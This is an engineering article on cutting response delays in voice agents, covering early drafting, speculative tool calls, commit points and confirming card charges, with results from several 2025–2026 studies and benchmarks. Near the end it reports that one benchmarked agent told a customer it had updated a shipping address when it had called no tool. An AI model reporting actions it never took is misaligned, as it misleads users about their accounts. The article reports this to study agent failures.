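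An agent can also save time by confirming the end of the turn sooner. If this takes 260 ms, Deepgram's median, the reply would come at 810 ms without any early drafting. That is 230 ms sooner than the reply from the agent with the slower recogniser, even when that agent drafts early.

Popoca Moran and colleagues found the same pattern in working agents. They played three agents recordings of a truck driver negotiating freight rates in Spanish and measured the wait at the driver's end of the connection. Two were three-part agents built with the toolkits Pipecat and LiveKit. The recogniser finished before the end-of-turn detector in 99.3% of Pipecat's replies and in all of LiveKit's, so a faster recogniser would hardly have shortened the wait.

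LiveKit starts the language model before it confirms the end of the turn, which saved a median of 189 ms. The driver still waited a median of 3.09 seconds, so this shortened the wait by only about 6%. Sending audio to and from LiveKit's server took about 640 ms, and replies that used a tool took about a second longer than those that didn't. Agents can also start tool calls early. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) reports that this cut one agent's median wait from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds.

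LiveKit was no faster than Pipecat when audio travel time was excluded. LiveKit's detector waits for 0.55 s of silence by default, compared with 0.2 s for Pipecat's, so the early start probably did little more than make up for the longer wait.

Developers who want to know how much time an early start saves should measure the delay from the caller's side. LiveKit's own delay figure was 22% shorter than the driver's actual wait, and Pipecat's was 9% shorter, mostly because neither figure includes the time the audio spends travelling.

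### Drafting while the caller is still speaking

With Flux, the agent drafts a reply only once the user's turn has probably ended. In *PredGen* (Li and Grover, 2025), the language model starts sooner, guessing at a reply from the first words of the request.

Suppose a caller asks a restaurant, "What time do you close on Sunday?" After "What time do you close", the model drafts "We close at eleven tonight", and the synthesiser prepares the audio. When "on Sunday" arrives, the model checks the draft against the longer request. It keeps "We close at" and replaces the rest with "nine on Sundays". The prepared audio is no longer usable, but the model has fewer words to write.

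Checking a draft is faster than writing one because a language model normally needs one pass through its network to write each token, but can check a whole draft in a single pass. In PredGen's strictest version, the model keeps the draft's tokens up to the first one it would not have chosen itself, so the final reply is exactly what it would have written from the complete request. A looser version accepts any token among the model's three most likely choices.

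The table shows the average time from the end of the request to the first sound of the reply, with a 7-billion-parameter model running on a single graphics card.

| Type of request | No early draft | Exact check | Top-three check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lmsys (chat) | 726 ms | 374 ms | 263 ms |
| MT-Bench (varied conversations) | 1,233 ms | 764 ms | 612 ms |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 1,559 ms | 1,371 ms | 627 ms |
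| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,670 ms | 1,120 ms | 361 ms |

The exact check nearly halves the wait for chat but saves only 12% for maths problems. Li and Grover suggest this is because maths problems contain many numbers, which are hard to guess from the first part of a request. Bookings pose the same difficulty, since a draft can't include the party size or the day before the caller says it. The top-three check is much faster on maths, but accuracy falls from 83% to 80%.

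In more than 10% of MT-Bench turns, the model accepted the whole first sentence of its draft, so the agent could play the prepared audio almost immediately. This happened more often on the second turn of a conversation, probably because the earlier exchange makes a follow-up question easier to guess.

Li and Grover fed in the requests as text, at 120 words a minute, without a speech recogniser. The early words were therefore never wrong, and the program knew exactly when each request ended. A phone agent has neither advantage. Combining their chat figures with the earlier budget, and assuming that the text is complete after 130 ms, gives these waits:

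- 500 + 726 = 1,226 ms if the agent waits for confirmation
- 130 + 726 = 856 ms if it starts drafting when the complete text arrives
- 130 + 374 = 504 ms if it drafts during speech, as PredGen does

Drafting during speech saves another 352 ms, but further improvements would gain almost nothing because the agent can't speak until it has confirmed the end of the turn at 500 ms.

Similar methods can speed up speech-to-speech models. In *Decode Before You Hear* (2026), four such models did some of their work before the next piece of audio arrived. This cut the delay before a response by an average of 73%, and the output was almost always identical. Ordinary processing had added 417 to 1,089 ms of delay.

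*RelayS2S* (Mai and Liang, 2026) shortens the wait after the system detects the end of the turn. A fast speech-to-speech model drafts the first few words of the reply, and the synthesiser can voice them while a stronger language model prepares the rest. A small trained checker tests whether the opening is good enough to use. On real dialogues, this made the first piece of the reply available 479 ms sooner on average and kept 99% of the stronger model's text quality. However, the agent can't withdraw an opening the caller has already heard. For example, "Yes, of course" would be an awkward start to answering a booking request if the stronger model then finds that the restaurant is full.

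*Voice-Light* (Braun, 2026) tested early drafts in a complete agent that can start one after at most 160 ms of silence. The median wait was 667 ms in the nine turns where the agent used a draft and 1,513 ms in the four where it didn't. Braun notes that drafts are more likely to be used in easy turns, so the 846 ms difference is not the time saved. Confirming the end of a turn took a median of 502 ms, so a draft could typically get a head start of little more than 400 ms. Braun was the only person who spoke to the agent.

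### Paying for discarded drafts

A discarded draft costs money even if the agent cancels it before the language model produces any output, because the model has usually already processed its instructions and the conversation so far. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' test, this input had a median length of 2,811 tokens for each request that the speech-to-speech agent passed to a text model. At that length, 60 discarded drafts per hundred turns would add about 170,000 input tokens.

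Deepgram suggests drafting with a smaller, cheaper model and calling the full model only when the turn is over. This costs less but may save no time, because the full model starts no sooner than it would without a draft. The draft still saves time if the small model's reply is good enough to use, or if the agent uses only the reply's opening words, as in RelayS2S. Developers can also raise the threshold for EagerEndOfTurn, which causes fewer false starts but saves less time.

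PredGen runs on the user's own graphics card, which would otherwise be idle while the user speaks, so its drafts take little computing power away from other work. A company that serves hundreds of callers at once has less idle capacity, and drafts for one caller could delay replies to another.

### Callers who have only paused

An agent can draft a reply without interrupting the caller, as long as it doesn't speak the draft aloud. It risks interrupting when it decides that the turn is over, and the length of a silence is a poor guide to that. Levinson and Torreira report that pauses within one person's turn are on average about 140 ms longer than the gaps between speakers. An agent that relied on silence alone and answered as fast as a person would often speak while the caller was still thinking.

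Early drafting can reduce interruptions if the developer uses the time saved to wait longer for confirmation that the turn is over. In the earlier budget, an agent with the faster recogniser could have the text and audio of its reply ready 680 ms after the caller stopped. It could then require 680 ms of silence instead of 500 ms without delaying the reply. For agents that use tools or search documents, Deepgram similarly recommends an early threshold of 0.4 and a final threshold of 0.85 instead of the usual 0.7.

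Pipecat's results show that an agent can often misjudge the end of a turn without interrupting the speaker. Its detector split the driver's sentences 513 times, almost once per recorded line, but the agent joined the pieces before it answered. The two voices overlapped only once in 77 calls.

Faster agents don't always interrupt more. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of several companies' voice agents, OpenAI's agent had the shortest delay, 0.90 s, and an interruption rate of 14%, while xAI's had a delay of 1.15 s and an interruption rate of 84%. However, OpenAI's agent mistakenly responded to nearly every "uh-huh" and to speech meant for someone else.

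If the agent starts too soon, it can still stop and let the caller speak. When Voice-Light detects the caller's voice, it lowers the volume of its reply and pauses within 500 ms. It then continues the same reply if the sound was only an "uh-huh", or cancels the rest if the caller has more to say.

The agent also has to remove unheard words from its record of the conversation. In one of Popoca Moran and colleagues' calls, Pipecat's agent had only begun to make an offer when the driver said "Ok". The driver never heard the end of the message, which asked whether they had a deal, but the record contained all of it. The language model treated "Ok" as the answer and registered an agreement at 16,500 pesos, although the driver had asked for 18,000. Voice-Light prevents this by adding words to the record only after the caller's browser confirms that it has played them.

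### Drafts based on words that change

If a recogniser offers no guarantee like Flux's, the agent has to compare the text it used to draft the reply with the final text. Voice-Light keeps the draft if only capitals, punctuation, spacing or apostrophes have changed, and discards it if any word has. This rule is safe but strict, because a correction from "a table" to "the table" delays the reply as much as one from "fifteen" to "fifty".

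*Jarvis* (2026) describes an agent for group conversations that adds late-arriving words to the same question and rewrites its answer. If the person asks a new question instead, the agent drops anything queued for the old one and stops any answer already playing.

*Heartbeat Thinking* (2026) prepares notes while the caller is speaking, instead of a finished reply. When the caller stops, a language model receives the notes with the final transcript and ignores any notes that later words contradict. A late "please" therefore doesn't make the notes useless, but the model still has to write the whole reply after the caller has finished, so this reduces the delay less than preparing a full reply early.

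*Voice Agents* (2026) proposes testing such safeguards with a call in which the caller starts a request, the agent prepares a plan, and the caller then says something that rules out the plan. The tester then checks what the agent cancelled and whether it had already acted outside the conversation.

All of these checks miss a word that is wrong from the start and never changes. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' test, the driver said "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". Deepgram's Nova-3 recogniser dropped the "five hundred" in 20 of 26 replies. (Deepgram says Flux matches Nova-3's transcription quality.) In 11 of the 12 replies that showed which amount the agent had understood, it was 18,000. A draft based on that text would pass every comparison, because the final text has the same mistake. The agent can catch it only by repeating the amount and letting the driver correct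 it.

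## Looking things up while the caller is still talking, with or without a transcript

An agent can delete a reply it drafted too soon, but charging the wrong card changes something outside the conversation. Starting tool calls early could also save the most time, because a search or booking system can take several seconds to respond, while drafting a reply early usually saves a few hundred milliseconds.

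A patient might tell a clinic's agent, "Move my appointment to Tuesday, no, Thursday, and charge the card ending in fifty". At 150 words a minute, the request takes 5.6 seconds to say. The table gives an invented example of an agent that acts on every partial transcript as soon as it can.

| Time | Newest text | What the agent does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | Move my appointment to Tuesday | Looks up free slots on Tuesday | The patient changes the day |
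| 2.8 s | no, Thursday | Looks up free slots on Thursday | The day stays the same |
| 5.6 s | and charge the card ending in fifteen | Charges the card ending in 15 | The recogniser changes "fifteen" to "fifty" |
| 5.8 s | and charge the card ending in fifty | Charges the card ending in 50 | The patient has paid twice |

The Tuesday look-up is wrong because the patient corrected themselves, and the first charge is wrong because the model revised its transcript. That charge goes through only if the patient has another card on file that ends in 15. The Thursday look-up is useful because it starts 2.8 seconds before the patient stops speaking, so a booking system that needs two seconds would have the free slots ready in time.

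### What starts an early call

*SHANKS* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cuts the caller's speech into four-second pieces. While the caller says the next piece, the model reasons about everything before it and can call tools. In the clinic example, the first piece would end at "charge the", after the patient has changed Tuesday to Thursday. Long pieces therefore keep the model from acting on some details that the caller soon corrects, but they leave only 1.6 seconds for early work in this example and none in a request shorter than four seconds.

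In *Stream RAG*, Arora, Khan and colleagues (2025) tried two triggers on factual questions that need a web search or a database of facts. The simpler one sends a new query after every piece of speech and runs all the queries in parallel. When the question ends, the system uses the earliest query that found the same top five web pages as the final query. This check is quick because finding the pages takes little time, and most of the delay comes from splitting up and ranking their text.

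The other trigger is a trained model, which receives the speech so far and its own previous query. It sends a new query only when the new words require one, and the new query cancels the old one. Early versions could fail to correct a wrong query. Partway through "Who founded Rare Beauty in 2019?", the model searched for the founder of Red Bull and then did not search again. Arora and colleagues fixed this by putting wrong earlier queries into a tenth of the training examples. Without these wrong queries, the accuracy of the model's written answers fell from 39.8% to 36.5%.

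If the system cancels old work whenever new text arrives, the model may never finish writing a tool call. *Heartbeat Thinking* starts a new attempt every 500 ms and lets the previous one finish, with at most two running at once. Later attempts can use the results of earlier ones, so the agent can find an order number and then look up that order before the caller stops talking. When the caller stops, the system cancels unfinished work and passes on the completed results and its notes.

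### Time saved and accuracy lost

The table compares agents with and without early calls. The tests differ in their tasks and in how they measure the wait, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| System and task | Wait without early calls | Wait with them | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream RAG, trained trigger, factual questions | 5.90 s | 5.32 s | 34.9% | 34.2% |
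| SHANKS, travel requests | 313 tokens | 54 tokens | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| SHANKS with a second pass | 313 tokens | 117 tokens | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Heartbeat Thinking, customer requests | 8.08 s | 4.39 s | 63% | 65% |
| Speculative Interaction Agents, research questions | 4.5 s | 3.6 s | 71.6% | 71.0% |
| Speculative Interaction Agents, laptop assistant | 7.6 s | 4.4 s | 54.9% | 53.2% |

SHANKS made 56.9% of the necessary calls correctly before the caller had finished, but completed far fewer requests. When an early call failed, the model seldom tried again. The second pass solves this by keeping the successful early calls and letting a model that has received the whole request make the rest. Chiang and colleagues counted the tokens the model still had to write after the caller stopped, instead of seconds, because the time depends on the hardware. At their model's speed of about 80 tokens a second,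 the second-pass version saves roughly 2.5 seconds, not counting the time the tools take to answer.

The requests in that test lasted 18.7 seconds on average and needed about five calls each, so an agent has much more to do before the speaker finishes than it does with the clinic's patient.

Stream RAG saved more time with human voices than with synthetic ones. On human recordings, it cut the wait from 5.4 to 3.6 seconds. Arora and colleagues link the larger saving to silence at the end of those recordings, which an ordinary agent waits through before it starts searching. An agent could therefore get some of the gain by searching as soon as the last word arrives, without acting on an unfinished sentence.

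The customer requests come from *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which contains 100 recordings of 12 people speaking with natural hesitations and changes of mind. On these recordings, Heartbeat Thinking started its first correct call an average of 4.37 seconds before the speech ended. The table compares Heartbeat Thinking with Pipecat, the fastest of three ordinary agents in the test. A slower agent, built with a Hugging Face toolkit, completed 75% of the requests after a wait of 8.39 seconds, so a developer who can tolerate the delay would do better to wait.

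Heartbeat Thinking did much better when callers gave all the details early. It started a correct tool call before the caller finished in 73.3% of recordings where every detail came within the first 70% of the speech, compared with 49.2% where the last detail came later. When callers changed their minds, it made a corrected tool call before they finished in 70.6% of cases.

The last two rows of the table come from *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which used a large cloud model and simulated the arrival of text. The researchers also tested small models on 177 requests that people had spoken aloud, with fillers and corrections left in. Early calls made the results worse in these tests. One model's accuracy fell from 22.0% to 13.6%, and its wait grew from 9.3 to 14.3 seconds, because it kept repeating the same actions. The waits are averages of only ten requests,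 but the results suggest that a small model on a phone may not be able to keep track of a request that is still changing.

*Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* uses a separate predictor to guess which results will be needed and fetch them while the caller is speaking. If none of them suits the finished request, the language model makes an ordinary tool call. This limits the harm from a bad guess, as the second pass does in SHANKS.

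### Calls that an agent can take back

Hooper and colleagues sort tools by hand into those that only read information and those that change something. The agent can use the read-only tools while the caller is speaking. For the others, the language model can prepare a tool call early, but the system holds it until a "commit point", when the caller's turn is over and the model has stopped editing its plan. Until then, the model can replace or cancel the tool call. Computer processors similarly hold back a write to memory until they have confirmed that the instruction should run.

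Under this rule, the clinic's patient would not pay twice. The model would prepare a charge to the card ending in 15, switch it to the card ending in 50 when the transcript changed, and send it once. The agent would still save the time it takes to choose the action and fill in the details.

Sorting tools into two groups is a good start, but the consequences of a call vary more than that:

| Call | When the agent could make it | If the request then changes |
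|---|---|---|
| Look up free slots | While the patient is speaking | Discard the result and search again |
| Hold a slot for five minutes | Once the day has stopped changing | Release the slot |
| Move the appointment | After the end of the turn | Move it back, unless someone has taken the old slot |
| Charge the card | After the patient confirms | Refund the money, though the charge stays on the statement |

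A look-up that only reads information can still leave a record. A lender's credit check, for example, can appear on the customer's credit file, so an agent should not run one before the caller has finished the sentence.

Heartbeat Thinking shows what can go wrong when an agent treats a reversible change like a look-up. In one recording, the agent put a $99.99 coffee maker in the caller's cart before hearing that the budget was $50. It then found one for $40 and told the caller it was in the cart, but gave the old total of $99.99. The new search had not removed the first coffee maker. In 4.0% of recordings, the agent answered from wrong or outdated results even though it had also made the right tool call.

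Even a harmless look-up causes trouble if the agent keeps the result after the caller changes the request. One caller in Lin and colleagues' study changed a destination from Rome to Milan and the date from June 1 to June 3. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 called the flight search 2.27 seconds before the caller finished and kept Rome as the destination. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime first called a tool 2.55 seconds after the caller finished and got both details right.

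Among the five speech-to-speech models that Lin and colleagues tested, those that called tools early more often tended to do worse when speakers corrected themselves. Grok called early in 41.6% of cases and completed 29.4% of the requests that contained a self-correction. GPT-Realtime called early in 10.8% and completed 58.8%. These completion rates appear to represent 5 and 10 successes out of 17 recordings, and the models differ in many other ways. Still, we would expect this pattern if early calls lock in details that the caller later changes.

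### What a final transcript can't rule out

An agent that waits for final text won't use a card number that the transcriber later revises, but its language model still has to interpret "no, Thursday" as a correction when the caller has already said Tuesday.

A final transcript can also arrive before the correction if the patient pauses after "Tuesday" to look at a diary. Lin and colleagues think something similar happened to their three-part agent, which also searched for flights to Rome. Whisper probably finalised the first destination before the caller corrected it, and the language model never received the correction.

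If the final transcript contains "fifteen", the agent needs evidence from outside the transcript to tell whether the caller meant "fifty". The clinic's records could provide some, since a patient whose only card ends in 50 can't have meant 15. If the patient has one card ending in 15 and another ending in 50, the agent has to ask which one they meant.

The agent could say, "I'll move your appointment to Thursday at ten and charge the card ending five zero. Is that right?" Reading the digits separately helps because "fifty" is easily confused with "fifteen". The question lets the patient correct a mistake by the recogniser or the language model, or mention a change of mind that came too late for the first request.

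That question has 18 words and takes about seven seconds to say, which is more time than any of the early calls above saved. It is worth asking before a charge but not before a look-up. While asking it, the agent can hold the Thursday slot and prepare the payment, so only the final step has to wait for the answer.

The patient also has to hear the question. To avoid a mistaken agreement like the one in the freight negotiation, the clinic's agent should accept a "yes" only if the patient says it after the agent's audio has played the full card number.

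### GPT Live 1 and Realtime Flash 1

An agent built on a speech-to-speech model has no partial text to revise, but the model can still mishear "fifty" and the patient can still change the day.

In November 2026, Microsoft added two such models to the platform where it offers voice agents. OpenAI's GPT Live 1 listens and speaks at the same time. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT Live has no separate end-of-turn detector in the audio path. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the model itself decides from moment to moment whether to respond or keep listening.

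GPT Live 1 leaves difficult reasoning and tool use to other models. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers choose which models and tools to pair with it, and on Microsoft's platform it can also pass tasks to a company's existing agents. The clinic could therefore keep its booking rules in a separate agent and let GPT Live 1 handle the conversation. The clinic would still have to prevent the voice model from passing on "move to Tuesday" before the patient has said "no, Thursday".

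OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* model page lists a price of $0.05 a minute ($3 an hour), plus the cost of the other models and tools. MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming costs $0.54 an hour, but a three-part agent also needs a language model and a synthesiser.

*A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a similar division of labour and tests it on Lin and colleagues' recordings. The listening model often spoke during the caller's pauses, with phrases such as "Okay, I am here", but it kept listening, so its tool calls usually took the complete request into account. A model that waited for the end of the turn still did better on some measures because it never made a tool call too soon.

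Microsoft's Realtime Flash 1, which is in preview, is a cheaper speech-to-speech model for routine work such as customer support and appointment scheduling. In Microsoft's internal test on τ³-Voice, a benchmark for voice agents, it scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.1. It scored 39.2 points higher than the smaller GPT-realtime-2.1-Mini.

### How τ³-Voice scores an agent

The benchmark is part of τ³-Bench, which the company Sierra released in March 2026. The additions include voice tests, a test of searching for knowledge, and corrections to older tasks, according to Barres, one of its developers. The voice part gives an agent 278 customer-service tasks, according to *τ-Voice*, with 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telephone company.

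A language model plays the customer, and a synthesiser turns its words into speech. In the harder version, software adds background noise and phone-line faults, gives some customers accents, and makes them interrupt. When the call ends, the scoring software compares the company's database with the correct result, so an agent that cancels the wrong order fails even if it sounds pleasant.

Realtime Flash 1 beat GPT-realtime-2.1 by 16.6 points on telephone-company tasks and by 3.5 on shop tasks, but trailed by 6.0 points on airline tasks. Its overall lead of 7.2 points fits an average that counts every task equally. On that basis, Microsoft's model completed about 19 more telephone-company tasks and four more shop tasks, but three fewer airline tasks, so nearly all of its lead comes from the telephone-company tasks. If the three kinds of company had equal weight, the lead would be 4.7 points.

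Three tasks are too few to show that Realtime Flash 1 is worse for airlines. But an airline has little reason to choose it based on the average, and a clinic would need to test the model on its own appointments and payments.

The benchmark also provides no evidence for or against early tool calls. Its simulated tools return results instantly, so an agent gains nothing by calling them sooner. Because the software checks the database at the end, an agent that moved an appointment to Tuesday and then to Thursday might well pass, even though a real patient could have received two conflicting text messages.

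Sierra reports that the best score by a speech-to-speech model on these tasks rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, while the best text agents scored about 85%. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a harder test of voice agents, has six simulated settings, and no system completed more than 67.4% of the tasks in any of them. In the setting where events continue while the agent is talking, the best result was 53.3%.

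### Audio or text

A model that works from audio can use information that a transcript omits. The patient's tone may make it clear that "no" cancels Tuesday, or that the patient was speaking to someone else in the room. A rising "fifty?", which a transcript might show as "fifty.", suggests that the patient isn't sure of the card number, which is a good reason to check before charging it. A listener can also tell from a drawn-out "and" that more is coming.

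A transcript's practical advantages matter most when an agent handles money. The clinic can read the text the agent acted on and remove card numbers before the text reaches another company's language model. It can also replace the language model without changing the recogniser. Microsoft's Voice Live offers text models such as GPT-5 alongside GPT-Realtime, so a developer can try text-based and speech-to-speech agents in the same service. A speech-to-speech agent can keep a transcript for its records, but if that transcript reads "fifty" and the model interpreted the audio as "fifteen", the clinic can't use the record to explain the charge.

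In Lin and colleagues' comparison, GPT-Realtime, which takes audio directly, did better than a three-part agent that combined Whisper with GPT-4o. It completed 60% of all requests, compared with 45% for the three-part agent. When speakers corrected themselves, it completed 58.8% of requests, compared with 17.6%. It also delivered its answer sooner, after 6.89 seconds on average, compared with 10.12.

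Newer three-part agents did much better on the same recordings. In the tests for *Heartbeat Thinking*, three of them completed 63% to 75% of the requests with one language model and 43% to 75% with another. The agent built with Pipecat fell from 63% to 43% when the language model changed. These scores aren't directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' because a different model judged the answers. But the choice of language model and toolkit can evidently make as much difference as the choice between audio and text.

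Speech-to-speech models may be better at understanding what a caller wants than at getting exact details right. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compares a small speech model with a recogniser and a text model of similar size. In several noisy examples, the speech model worked out the request even though the transcript was badly garbled. In another, it identified the task but replaced "rap" with "rock", which a correct transcript would have prevented. A similar mistake at the clinic would be understanding that the patient wants to pay but charging the wrong card.

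The failures in *τ-Voice* support the same conclusion. Its speech-to-speech agents often failed to identify customers because they got names and email addresses wrong, even when the customer spelled them out. They also made mistakes that were not caused by mishearing. One agent told a customer that it had updated a shipping address when it had not called any tool.

Sierra's benchmark can also run three-part agents, but the company had not published a comparison when it reported those results. A clinic that wants to make its own could follow *From Text to Voice* (2026), which gives an agent the same tasks as correct text, as audio and as a recogniser's transcript. If the agent fails with correct text, the recogniser didn't cause the failure. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) adds a control by pairing the recogniser with the same language model that the speech model contains, so a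 stronger language model can't account for the result. The clinic should include callers who change their minds, and log the start time and contents of each tool call.

Either design can produce those logs. A speech-to-speech model still has to write out the tool's name and details such as the day and the card number, so software can inspect the tool call and hold the charge until the patient says yes.
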